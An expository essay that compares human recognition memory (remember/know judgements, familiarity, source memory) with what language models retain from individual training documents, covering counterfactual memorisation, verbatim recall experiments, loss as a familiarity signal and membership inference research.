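# Limits of applying human memory theory to language models' knowledge of their training data

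## Human recognition memory, and how a language model is trained

Recognition memory is the ability to judge that one has encountered something before, such as a face, a word or a page of a book. Psychologists explain it mainly through the concepts of familiarity, recollection and source memory. Researchers who work on large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, have begun to use these concepts to study whether a model can identify the texts its developers trained it on.

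In the simplest case, a user pastes a paragraph into a chat and asks the assistant whether the paragraph was in its training data. The assistant may say yes and name a book, say no, or say that it cannot know. Near-copies aside, the paragraph either was in the data or was not, a fact that machine-learning researchers call its membership. It is much less clear whether the assistant's reply is related to membership at all.

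A person who is shown a paragraph and asked "have you read this?" may say yes for several reasons. She may recall reading the page on a train last winter. The sentences may only seem familiar. She may know that she read it because it was on the syllabus of a course she took, but remember nothing of the reading. Or she may infer that she must have read it at some point, because it is the opening of a famous novel and she studied literature. This inference requires no memory of the paragraph. Much of the psychology of recognition consists of attempts to distinguish these reasons for saying yes.

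### Remembering and knowing

In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which concerns events that a person lived through at a particular place and time, from semantic memory, which concerns general facts, concepts and language. For example, a person uses episodic memory to recall that a friend spilled coffee on the sofa last Tuesday, and semantic memory to recall that coffee contains caffeine. In *Episodic Memory*, Tulving (2002) described episodic memory as being about "what", "where" and "when". He acknowledged that, contrary to his assumption in 1972, the classic laboratory experiments had hardly examined it, because they gave people a list of words and tested them only on the "what".

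He also faulted those experiments for treating a correct answer as proof of a mental state. If someone correctly says a word was on the list, the experimenter assumes that she consciously recollects seeing it there. Later research showed that people can give the same answer when they recollect seeing the word, when they just know it was on the list, or when they have no awareness of having seen it before.

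In 1985, Tulving addressed this by asking people whether they remembered an item or simply knew it. As Gardiner (1988) describes in *Functional aspects of recollective experience*, participants wrote "R", for "remember", next to an item if they could consciously recollect its earlier occurrence, and "K", for "know", if they recalled or recognised it on some other basis. The share of "remember" responses fell over a one-week delay and rose with people's confidence in their answers. Gardiner's own instructions explained the difference with everyday examples. Most people asked for their own name simply know it, without recalling a particular event, but when asked what film they saw last, they usually remember something of the evening.

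Gardiner then tested whether the two responses behave differently. He gave 32 undergraduates a list of 36 words, falsely telling them he was collecting word associations. Half of them wrote down a word related in meaning to each item, and the other half wrote a rhyme. An hour later they tried to pick out the 36 words from among 36 new ones. Students who had attended to meaning recognised more words, as expected, but the whole advantage was in their "remember" responses. "Know" responses were equally common in both groups. Nearly all the students gave more of them to old words than to new ones, so they were not guesses. Gardiner argued against the simplest explanation, that "remember" and "know" are just names for strong and weak memories, because better encoding should help weak memories too. In a second experiment he tested some participants after a week, and by then they gave "know" responses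 about as often to new words as to old ones.

Psychologists still disagree about what a "know" response measures. Tulving linked it to semantic memory, while later researchers, according to *Repetition priming affects guessing not familiarity*, mostly link it to a feeling of familiarity. *Face Validity of Remembering and Knowing*, a review of the method, reports that researchers have used it to contrast remembering with semantic memory, to contrast it with familiarity, and to measure the strength of memory traces. A more basic difficulty for the chat assistant is that the procedure relies on self-reports of an inner state. Results like Gardiner's give some reason to trust people's reports, since "remember" and "know" responses follow different patterns that the participants had no obvious motive to invent. But a language model can print either word as easily as any other, and we can't assume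 that its choice tracks anything.

Tulving's later definition of episodic memory also requires a self, a sense of subjective time, and an awareness of reliving the past, which he called "autonoetic". He thought this kind of memory was probably unique to humans, and the definition would rule out language models without any testing. But Tulving also allowed that people can know about their own past without reliving it. It makes sense to ask whether a model has something like this weaker form of access, meaning information about a particular past exposure that it can use in an answer.

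### Familiarity, recollection and source

Familiarity is a graded sense of having met something before, without details of the meeting. *Recognizing* (Mandler, 1980) gives the standard illustration. You see a man on a bus and are sure that you have seen him before. You then try to work out whether he is someone from work, a film star or the milkman. Eventually you realize that he is the butcher from the supermarket. The initial certainty is familiarity, and the search that ends in an identification is what Mandler called retrieval.

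Mandler himself warned that the butcher-on-the-bus case is unusual. The two processes ordinarily run together, and both contribute to the judgement. Tunney, Mullett and colleagues call the butcher a rhetorical device in *Does the butcher-on-the-bus phenomenon require a dual-process explanation?*, and they ran two experiments to test whether the case is evidence for two processes. Some theorists hold that recognition rests on a single scale of memory strength, a view that *Event-related potentials and the study of memory retrieval* contrasts with the two-process one.

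In Mandler's account, repeated exposure binds an item's features more tightly together, which people experience as familiarity. Retrieval depends instead on links between the item and other things in memory. He cites an experiment by Atkinson, Hermann and Wescourt in which some words appeared only in irrelevant instructions. When those words later served as wrong answers in a recognition test, they showed the effects of added familiarity. So a person can correctly feel that they have seen a word before but wrongly conclude that it was on the list. A reader who had seen our paragraph only as a quotation in a review could make the same kind of mistake.

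Familiarity also seems to fade sooner. Mandler and two colleagues had people sort unrelated words into categories of their own choosing, and found that the sorting had little effect on recognition immediately afterwards but a much larger effect five weeks later. Mandler proposed that familiarity had decayed by then, so people relied more on retrieval, which the sorting had helped. In Gardiner's experiment, "know" responses were no longer useful after a week, which also suggests that familiarity fades sooner.

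Recollection is the retrieval of details of the particular occasion on which one encountered something. *A Roadmap for Understanding Memory* defines it more strictly, as a cue bringing to mind specific details of an episode that were present at the original event but are absent at the moment of retrieval. Under this definition, someone who recollects having read the pasted paragraph recalls something that the page in front of her does not contain.

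Source memory is memory for where, when or how one acquired a piece of information. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* gives the example of a diner who remembers enjoying a dish and needs to know which restaurant served it. People generally find the source harder to remember than the item itself. According to one influential account, which *Monitoring what is real* summarises, memories carry no label for their source, so people have to infer it from what the memory is like.

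### How developers train a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take four or five. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are random at the start of training, so the model's predictions are random too.

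Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The training program takes text from a very large collection, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and scores the result. The score is the loss. For one token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next: about 0.69 if that probability was a half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and zero if the model was certain and right. For a text of T tokens the loss is the average,

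L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over all positions. A low loss means that the model predicts the text well.

The program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. This list of slopes is the gradient, ∇L. It moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

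new weights = old weights − η · ∇L,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. (The methods in actual use also take account of earlier gradients, which changes the size and direction of the step somewhat but not the idea.)

Each training step uses a batch of text, which for a large model can hold millions of tokens from thousands of unrelated documents. The program averages the loss over the whole batch and adjusts the weights once. Developers commonly train on most of the collection once and on sources they value a few times. Our paragraph may therefore have had one exposure, meaning one occasion on which it helped to adjust the weights, or a great many if hundreds of websites carried copies of it.

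During training, a paragraph contributes one term among thousands to an average used to update the model's weights. The procedure does not record that the model was exposed to the paragraph. Any trace that survives is a difference in the weights. In discussing deletion, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe the effect of each training example as dispersed throughout the model and hard to follow in the *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*. A company can delete a file from a database, but to remove a document from a trained model, it must either find and undo the document's effects or train the model again without it.

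After pretraining, a language model does little except continue text. If someone types "Was this paragraph in your training data?", it may well continue with three more questions, as though the text came from a questionnaire. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by adjusting its weights further, with example conversations and with methods that reward preferred answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques used after pretraining, including letting a model use more computing power while it answers. The example conversations usually include some about the assistant itself, such as its name, who made it, and what it can and cannot know. Post-training can therefore determine how the assistant words its reply to the question, and perhaps whether it says yes or no, even though the paragraph played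 no part in that stage.

After training, the weights stay fixed, so a user's conversation does not alter them. The model answers using the weights and the text in its context window, which includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents that the user or a search tool has added. *Memory in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), treats both as kinds of memory, "parametric" for the weights and "contextual" for the state that the model builds up from its input. It adds an "external" kind for documents that the system looks up. Its broad definition of memory covers any persistent state that is written at one time and can affect the output later.

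When asking whether a paragraph was in the training data, it is better to separate text in the context window from information stored in the model's weights. A pasted paragraph is fully available in the context window while the model answers. The model can quote it, summarise it and comment on its style whether or not it was in the training data, much as a person can discuss a page open in front of them. In the model's response, only an effect that comes from the weights can bear on membership. If the assistant finds the paragraph on a public site through a web search, that is relevant, but an outsider could find the same evidence.

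The word "memorisation" causes further confusion. In machine learning, a model has memorised a text, roughly speaking, if its training left it able to produce output that closely resembles that text. Cooper and colleagues report that lawyers and computer scientists at their workshop repeatedly misunderstood each other's use of such words. The lawyers, for example, took "pre-training" to mean the preparation of data before any training began. Cooper and colleagues also point out that an actor sets out to memorise a script, whereas the training program treats the examples that a model ends up memorising no differently from the rest. People also distinguish what they deliberately memorised from what they happen to remember, but this distinction has no counterpart in a model. Showing that a model has memorised our paragraph tells us about its weights and its output, but not whether it can also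 answer correctly when a user asks about the paragraph.

### Three claims that an analogy can make

Someone who says that a language model "recognises" a text from its training, as a person would, may be claiming any of the following.

- The behavioural claim: on a memory test, the model produces the same pattern of right and wrong answers as people do.
- The process claim: the model contains separate processes that correspond to the human ones, for instance one that does the work of familiarity and another that does the work of recollection.
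- The causal claim: what the model reports about a text depends on the trace which that text left in the weights.

Evidence for one of these can be worthless for another. *Memory GAPS* (Chauvet, 2024) provides an example by adapting one of Tulving's tests for Mistral-7B, a small language model. Chauvet gave the model 48 common words to memorise, then presented cue words and asked whether each was on the list. Some cues were on the list, while others were strong associates of listed words, rhymed with them, or were unrelated to them. In the immediate condition, the list and the question were in the same prompt. In the delayed condition, the list came at the start of a chat and the questions followed. The figures show how often the model, and people in Tulving's original experiment, accepted a cue as having been on the list.

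| Cue word | People, immediate | People, delayed | Model, immediate | Model, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Associate of a word on the list | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Rhyme of a word on the list | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Chauvet says the model generally performed comparably to people across the recognition and recall tests, apart from some extreme differences. For recognition, that seems generous. The model made no mistakes in the immediate condition, but in the delayed one it accepted words from the list barely more often than unrelated words, while people still told them apart easily. When he asked it after the delay for the word at a given position, it answered from some other list, which on one occasion consisted entirely of fruit. Newer models can handle far longer conversations and would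 presumably do better, but even an exact match with the human results would support only the behavioural claim, not the other two. Most importantly, the words to be remembered were in the context window, so the test could not have revealed anything about a trace of training.

The process claim needs the kind of evidence that Gardiner offered for people, in which a manipulation changes one type of response but not the other. Language model researchers can test this more directly than psychologists can, because they can look inside the network for two distinct signals and alter each one.

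A correct answer does not establish the causal claim that the trace influenced the answer. Suppose the pasted paragraph comes from an encyclopaedia article about a small village. The assistant may answer yes because the paragraph is written like an encyclopaedia and developers are known to train models on encyclopaedias. It would also answer yes for a paragraph in that style written this morning. The direct test is to train two models that differ only in whether this paragraph was in the data, and ask both the question many times. If they answer yes equally often, the trace had no influence on the answer. For a large model, this means paying for a second training run, so researchers have to work with smaller models, add the text in a short extra round of training, or use an indirect comparison.

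The causal claim could also hold without the other two. If a model's answer depended only on a single number, such as how well it predicts the paragraph, the answer would be a real if crude report on its training, even if nothing inside the model resembled recollection. Conversely, a post-trained model might reproduce the human pattern of "remember" and "know" responses, including the effect of a week's delay, without any trace of the test items in its weights, because its training data includes the papers that describe the pattern.

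## What a model keeps from one training document

In Tulving's account, remembering starts with an event, such as reading a page at a particular place and time. Encoding turns the event into an engram, or memory trace. Later a cue, such as seeing the same page, combines with the engram in a process Tulving called "ecphory", and the result determines what the reader recollects. The account depends on each engram belonging to one event. Otherwise, it would make little sense to ask whether the reader remembers this reading of the page or another one.

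Chauvet matched the parts of this scheme to parts of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. His table matches the engram to a vector embedding, a list of numbers that represents a piece of the network's input, and semantic memory to everything learned in pretraining. This fits his word-list test, where the list was in the prompt, but it means a training document has no engram of its own. He also cites Tulving's broader definition of an engram as whatever differs in the memory system after encoding. Training produces such differences, because each update changes the weights, but it is harder to say whether any part of the change belongs to one document.

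### One weight update

The training program usually doesn't treat documents as units in the first place. It joins texts end to end and cuts the result into sequences of equal length, so one sequence may hold the end of a recipe and the start of a court ruling. Averaging the loss over a batch of B sequences amounts to averaging their gradients, g₁ to g_B, so in the simplest method one update changes the weights by

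Δw = −(η/B) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B).

In a batch of only four sequences, the one with our pasted paragraph might give a slope of 0.8 for a single weight, and the others −0.2, 0.1 and −0.3. The average is 0.1, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the program lowers the weight by 0.001. Without the paragraph, the other three would have averaged about −0.13, and the program would have raised the weight instead. But the program stores only the new weight, and four slopes of 0.1 would have produced the same one. Billions of weights together hold far more information than this, but the paragraph's contribution isn't separated or labeled, and the next batch changes the same weights again.

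Most training methods also spread the share over time by adding a running average of earlier gradients to each step. The influence of an old gradient in that average shrinks by a constant factor per step. Chang, Park and colleagues used a factor of 0.9 in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). At that rate, a paragraph's gradient has about a third of its original influence after ten steps and about half a percent after fifty.

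The size of the change also depends on what the model has already learned. If it predicts the paragraph well, the slopes are mostly small and training on the paragraph changes the weights little. The developer could in principle look up the step at which this training happened. But the change from that step is added to the changes from all the others, and the same text would have produced a different change a month earlier.

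### Measuring the effect of one document

Since nobody can find a document's trace by inspecting the weights, researchers compare models that had the document with models that did not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined a score for this. In terms of loss, the counterfactual memorisation of a text x is

mem(x) = (mean loss on x of models trained without x) − (mean loss on x of models trained with x).

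A score near zero means the models predict x about equally well whether or not they were trained on it. The definition works with any measure of performance. Zhang and colleagues used accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is right. With accuracy, the subtraction is reversed so that a higher score still means more memorisation.

Training involves random choices, so two models, one trained with document x and one without, differ for too many other reasons to isolate the effect of x. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving every model a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from roughly 300, so they could use the same 400 models to score every document in the collection.

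In the news collection, an announcement printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, which means that models trained on it correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that were not. An automatically generated notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because a model can learn nearly everything in it from hundreds of similar notices. Eighty-five percent of documents scored 0.2 or lower. Each model went through its data sixty times, so these scores do not measure the effect of a single exposure.

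Zhang and colleagues drew on Tulving's distinction. They wanted models to have semantic memory without episodic memory, and proposed the score as a way to detect episodic memory. The score does identify documents whose particular details affected the models, but it is computed from hundreds of training runs, and no single model contains the comparison. A drug trial has the same structure. The difference between the two groups shows what the drug does, but a patient who recovers can't tell from her recovery whether she would have recovered anyway. Similarly, a model that predicts our paragraph well contains no version of itself trained without the paragraph, so any sign of the exposure has to be found in that model alone.

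### Forty copies of a news story

Suppose a news agency sends out a story about a flood, and forty websites publish it. Most write their own headline, several cut the last paragraph, and one adds a quotation from the mayor. A developer trains a model once on each of the forty pages. The model is exposed forty times to the sentences that every site kept and once to the mayor's words. A program that looks for exact copies of whole pages may report that each page occurs once. The number of exposures to "the story" depends on how much a page can differ from the original and still count as the same story.

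Zhang and colleagues counted two articles as near-duplicates if their edit similarity, a measure of how few changes turn one text into the other, was above 0.7. About 38,000 of roughly two million news articles had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, articles with more near-duplicates tended to have lower memorisation scores (a correlation of −0.39).

The flood story shows why. A model that trains on a random quarter of the collection, without one particular copy, will still have about ten of the other thirty-nine. The chance that it has none is 0.75³⁹, or about one in 75,000, so even among 400 models, almost certainly every one would have trained on at least one copy. Each page therefore scores close to zero, although the models may predict the shared text very well. Measuring the story's effect would require withholding all forty pages together and deciding whether to withhold the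 column that quotes half of it.

When web pages share text, training on one is partly training on the others. Zhang and colleagues found an agency report about a book by the retired pope Benedict XVI on two websites in nearly identical form. Training on one copy raised the models' accuracy on the other by 12 percentage points. "Was this page in your training data?" is therefore a poor question to ask a model, regardless of how it would answer. A person who reads the same news story on two sites has two encounters with it, even if she later confuses them. A model also trains on the two copies on separate occasions, but the training procedure doesn't push it to keep them distinct.

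Miscounting how often a text occurs in the training data can make a model's memory look better than it is. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined rare texts that a Pythia model seemed to have memorised. More than half followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt. About a fifth were variants of text that occurred elsewhere in the data, differing in spacing, punctuation or wording. Most of the rest were regular patterns, such as numbers in order. Either the model had been trained on such a text more often than the count suggested, or it could have produced the text without having been trained on it.

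### What repetition does

Huang and colleagues then ran a controlled test. Pythia's developers have published its training data and copies of the models saved at many points during training, so others can resume training from any of those points. Huang and colleagues inserted an internet passage newer than the original data into the first batch, trained for 200 steps, and repeatedly gave the model pieces of the passage to continue. With batches of 128 sequences, the model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced at best about 12 tokens in a row, less than a typical sentence. When the passage's tokens were in random order, it reproduced about five. Pythia's actual batches were eight times larger, which further reduces the influence of a single passage. Huang and colleagues concluded that models with fewer than 6.9 billion weights are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage from one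 exposure.

Repetition lengthened the stretches a model could reproduce, and more so in better models. A model with 2.8 billion weights reproduced longer stretches after 20 exposures than one with 160 million did after 40. The largest models today are far bigger than either, so the 12-token figure is not a reliable estimate for them.

Verbatim recall is a coarse measure because a passage can change a model's weights without the model being able to reproduce it. Chang and colleagues looked for smaller effects. They wrote passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them while continuing to train OLMo, another open model, with 7 billion weights. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical form, and some ten times in different words, with 100 steps between appearances. After every step, they measured the probability the model gave to key phrases in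 the original sentence, in a paraphrase, and in questions that required combining several sentences.

Even a single exposure immediately raised these probabilities. The gain was largest for the original wording and smallest for combined facts, and it shrank as training continued on other text. Ten exposures produced a larger gain because each one came before the previous gain had fully faded. Identical copies raised the probabilities more than paraphrases did, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the probabilities were similar for both. Chang and colleagues suggest that models know little about obscure subjects because the gain from one mention disappears before the next mention comes, so nothing accumulates.

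Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints memorised longer passages, while Chang and colleagues found that the immediate gain from an exposure was no greater at later checkpoints. Both can be right because they measured different things. A later checkpoint is better at predicting ordinary text, so it may complete a passage with less help from the trace, even if it is no better at storing text. Huang and colleagues offer some support for this. When they disrupted the model's internal representation of the prompt, only some of the recited tokens changed. The model apparently reconstructed the others as it would in any text.

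The effect of a document can also depend on how many others cover the same subject. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They wrote many biographies of each person by combining different sentence templates, and never repeated one. They then tested the models on wordings held back for that person, so a model had to learn the facts, rather than memorise a text, to succeed.

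Learning went through three phases. The models first learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. They then reached a plateau, during which they had learned nothing about any particular person. After the plateau, they began to connect people with their attributes. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. One explanation is that a model needs several biographies of the same person before it can learn from the data that the attributes belong to her. Zucchet and colleagues also showed that the network develops the internal connections it uses to look up a name during the plateau. When they gave a new model these connections from a trained one, the plateau disappeared. They suspect that the final model does not retain data from before the end of the plateau. If so, hundreds of early exposures might leave nothing that a later question could bring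 out.

By the end of training, the model can state where someone was born, but it did not learn this from any single biography. When a fact is repeated in varied wording, the model can retrieve it more easily and depends less on any one document for it. Something similar seems to happen in people, since hardly anyone who knows that Paris is the capital of France can say where they learned it.

### A neocortex without a hippocampus

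Complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland and two colleagues proposed in 1995, explains why a brain might need two kinds of learning. As Fontaine and Alexandre (2025) summarise it in *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex*, the hippocampus rapidly stores individual experiences in sparse patterns that barely overlap. It represents two similar dogs quite differently, which keeps the memories apart. The neocortex learns slowly and uses dense, overlapping patterns. It represents the two dogs alike and so acquires general knowledge about dogs. A system like the neocortex tends to overwrite old knowledge when it learns new material without revisiting the old. According to the theory, the hippocampus holds new experiences and replays them, interleaved with older ones, until the neocortex has absorbed them.

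The weights of a language model look much like the slow system. They change in small steps, and all documents share them. They also show the predicted weakness. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model only on biographies of new people, it lost much of what it knew about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the old people reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop.

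Developmental amnesia provides the human evidence that best fits this reading. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampi had been damaged early in life, in one case at birth. They could not reliably describe their day or keep track of appointments, yet they attended mainstream schools, and their language and factual knowledge were roughly in the normal range. So a person can apparently learn many facts while remembering few of the occasions when they learned them, and much the same could be said of a language model. Kenneth Norman and Randall O'Reilly extended the theory to recognition in 2003. In their model, the neocortex can supply a graded signal of familiarity, while recollection of specific details depends on the hippocampus. If the comparison with language models is sound, their weights should support familiarity but little recollection.

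The human side of the comparison has two weaknesses. The three patients' hippocampi were damaged rather than absent, so their learning was not purely neocortical. Researchers also disagree about what the neocortex stores. Under the standard consolidation theory, which Fontaine and Alexandre contrast with McClelland's, episodic memories themselves move to the neocortex over time. Patients with hippocampal damage often recall the distant past better than recent years, which supports this theory, but later studies found that their truly episodic recall of old events suffers too. If the standard theory is right, a system's resemblance to a neocortex doesn't show that it lacks memories of episodes.

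Fontaine and Alexandre tested whether a neocortex-like network can store single examples. Their network had three layers, with only 35 units in the middle one, and learned to predict images of handwritten fours and sevens. After training on 64 images, it could complete the bottom half of an image from the top half with the right details. After training on about 10,000, it produced convincing digits but lost the details. It sometimes drew a bar across the middle of a digit that had none, because many other training digits had one.

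They take this as support for the theory, because a real neocortex receives far too much input to keep each item. The result is harder to apply to language models. The network was tiny, and the two experiments used slightly different learning methods, so they differed in more than the number of images. A large language model can reproduce some passages after training on billions of others, if those passages appeared often enough in its training data. Dense, shared weights can evidently hold specific content, within limits set by capacity and repetition. Even the small network needed many passes over its 64 images.

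### Information that a model has but cannot use

Someone who keeps a trace of an event should also be able to use details that did not matter at the time. Psychologists call this latent learning. In the classic experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they later became hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the right place. Damage to the hippocampus and the surrounding region impairs latent learning in some cases but not all.

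Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that training a network's weights produces little latent learning. In one test, they trained small transformers from scratch on thousands of invented codes. Some documents defined a code by listing which symbol stands for which, and others used the code to encode a message. For some codes, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. The models could recite these definitions, and could encode the missing symbols correctly when the definition was in the context window, but they failed almost completely without it. In a second test, the models learned facts about invented entities in one direction and could not state them in the other, although they could reverse a fact when it was in the context window.

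Lampinen and colleagues then gave models the relevant training documents in the context window, mixed with irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. These models did very well on both tests. This suggests that the information had been in the data all along, and that the weights had kept it in a form tied to how the documents used it. The models without retrieval could not go back over a document with a new question in mind, as a person can with a remembered page.

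This result has limits. The experimenters found the right document for the models, and finding it is the hardest part of remembering. Retrieval also helped far less when no training document showed how to use information given earlier in the same document. Success on the reversed facts then fell to around 12%. Models without retrieval did fairly well where the data contained strong associations, such as that other birds have wings. A model that can recite a definition might also write it out and then apply it, as current assistants often do when they reason before answering. That would let the model use the content, but a recited definition contains no information about the document or the occasion from which the model learned it.

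### The context window as a hippocampus

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) compare a language model's weights to the cortex. They compare learning within the context window to the hippocampus, because this learning takes in arbitrary new details immediately. They liken further training on such material to the consolidation of memories during sleep.

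The comparison captures the difference in speed, but the step that the theory makes central, in which the fast system gradually teaches the slow one, is usually missing. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, object to treating stored text as learning. They class the context window as working memory, which lasts for one session, and reserve "episodic" for external stores that a system searches. Most deployed systems never train on what is in those stores, so their weights don't change from session to session. Xu and colleagues compare such a system to a person who writes lessons in a diary and benefits from them only when she consults it.

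The problem is more basic for training documents, because pretraining leaves no fast, specific record to replay. In the theory, an experience enters the hippocampus first and reaches the neocortex through replay. During pretraining, our paragraph passes through the model's input once, when the program computes its loss. The program then discards the activity that the paragraph caused and keeps only the change to the weights. When a user pastes the paragraph into a chat years later, the context window holds a record of the pasting but not of the training step. A developer could keep the whole training collection and let the assistant search it. This would settle many questions about whether a document was in the training data, but the assistant would be searching an archive rather than using what its weights retain.

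## Familiarity with a text: prediction loss as a recognition signal

After a model trains on a paragraph, it predicts that paragraph slightly better, so its loss there falls. This makes loss the obvious candidate for a model's equivalent of familiarity. Like familiarity, loss comes in degrees and contains no details of the encounter. Psychologists have a standard way to measure how well such a signal separates old items from new ones, and it also works for networks.

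### Strength and criterion

Signal detection theory treats recognition as a decision based on a noisy quantity. Every item on a memory test evokes some familiarity. Old words, those from the study list, feel more familiar on average, but familiarity also varies for other reasons, so some new words feel more familiar than some old ones. The familiarity of old and new words therefore forms two overlapping distributions. In the simplest version of the theory, both are normal with the same spread, and the distance between their means, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′.

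To answer, a person also needs a criterion, the strength above which she says "old". If new items centre on 0, old items on d′, and the criterion is c, then

hit rate = Φ(d′ − c) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−c),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A hit is an "old" response to an old item, and a false alarm is an "old" response to a new one. Suppose d′ is 1. A reader with her criterion at 0 accepts 84% of old items and 50% of new ones. If she moves it to 1, she accepts 50% of old items and 16% of new ones. Her memory is no worse than before, although she now says "old" much less often. Similarly, post-training might make an assistant more or less willing to say yes without changing what its weights retain.

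Subtracting one equation from the other removes the criterion and gives d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate). For listed and unrelated words in Chauvet's comparison, this gives people a d′ of about 2.2 immediately after study and 1.5 after the delay. The model's d′ after its delay was about 0.13.

Machine-learning researchers usually report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen old item has a greater strength than a randomly chosen new one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between two independent strengths has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, and therefore

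AUC = Φ(d′/√2).

An AUC of 0.7 corresponds to a d′ of √2 × 0.524, or about 0.74. When old and new items are equally common, the best criterion lies halfway between the centres of the two distributions and classifies Φ(0.37), or about 64%, of items correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A criterion that limits false alarms to 1% of new items would catch about 6% of the old ones.

*Familiarity Breeds Differentiation* (McClelland and Chappell, 1998) models human recognition memory with detectors that learn to estimate the conditional probabilities of an item's features. A language model's loss on a text also depends on conditional probabilities. But each detector belongs to a particular item, while a language model uses the same weights for every text.

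### Six hundred sentences

The most direct test of loss as familiarity is Orhan's (2023) *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, which followed the design of Roger Shepard's 1967 experiment on people's recognition of sentences. Orhan collected 6,007 sentences from four blogs, using only posts recent enough that the models could not have trained on them. From these he drew 600 study sentences at random, and 600 others as foils, the new items in a recognition test. He then trained 19 models, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, on the study sentences for one, two or three passes.

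On each trial, Orhan compared a model's loss on a study sentence with its loss on a foil, and counted the trial as correct if the study sentence had the lower loss. This design needs no criterion, and the share of correct trials directly estimates the AUC. After a single exposure, nearly all the models were close to perfect, and all of them scored above the human figure from Shepard's experiment. Shepard's sentences were shorter and simpler, so his participants probably had the easier task.

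Orhan then made the foils harder. Some were paraphrases of the study sentence, and others differed from it by a single synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". Accuracy fell somewhat but stayed very high, so the exposure had affected the models' predictions of the exact wording as well as the topic. In another test the study items were strings of 25 random words from *Moby Dick*, and the foils were ordinary sentences. Before training, the models had a much lower loss on the ordinary sentences, but after one exposure to the random strings, they had a lower loss on those strings.

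Recognition was also easier than recall, and it lasted longer. When Orhan gave the models the first half of a study sentence, they could not reliably complete it after one exposure, though most could after three. He then took a model with 6 billion weights that had seen the sentences three times and continued training it on news articles. Its recall dropped steeply within about ten updates, then declined slowly. Its recognition declined far less, even over 100,000 updates. It soon could no longer complete any of the strings of random words, but its loss still separated them from random strings it had not studied.

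Completing a sentence word for word is a different task from remembering the occasion on which one read it, and Orhan did not test that kind of memory. The result therefore does not establish a reversal of the human pattern, in which familiarity seems to fade sooner than recollection.

The comparison with people needs caution for two reasons. First, Orhan searched for the learning rates and batch sizes that gave the best memory, in about 20,000 training runs altogether, whereas developers choose these settings to make a model good at predicting text in general. Second, Shepard's participants judged which sentence they had seen, but Orhan's models never answered a question. A program outside the model compared two losses, so the results concern a trace that an experimenter can read, not the model's own answers.

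*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to asking the model whether an item is old or new. It measures the evidence behind an answer as the logarithm of P(old)/P(new), the ratio of the probabilities the model gives to the two responses. But as in Chauvet's test, the model saw the study list in its prompt rather than being trained on it.

### One document among millions

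In privacy research, a membership inference attack is an attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues applied one of the strongest known attacks to models with up to a billion weights.

The attack relies on reference models, which have the same design as the model under investigation but a different selection of training data. Hayes and colleagues trained each of 128 reference models on a random half of a pool of web documents, much as Zhang and colleagues did to score counterfactual memorisation. The attack tests whether the investigated model's loss on a document fits better with the losses of the reference models that were trained on it or of those that were not. The aim is to determine whether that particular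 model was trained on the document, rather than to score the document.

After one pass through an amount of data typical for their size, the models had AUCs between 0.547 and 0.699. The largest, with about a billion weights, had an AUC of 0.553, which allows at best 54% correct answers if the distributions have the textbook shape. A different random order of the training data could also reverse many of the verdicts on individual documents.

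Repeating documents in training made them easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half of its data, instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Another model's AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Documents from late in training also tended to be easier to detect than early ones.

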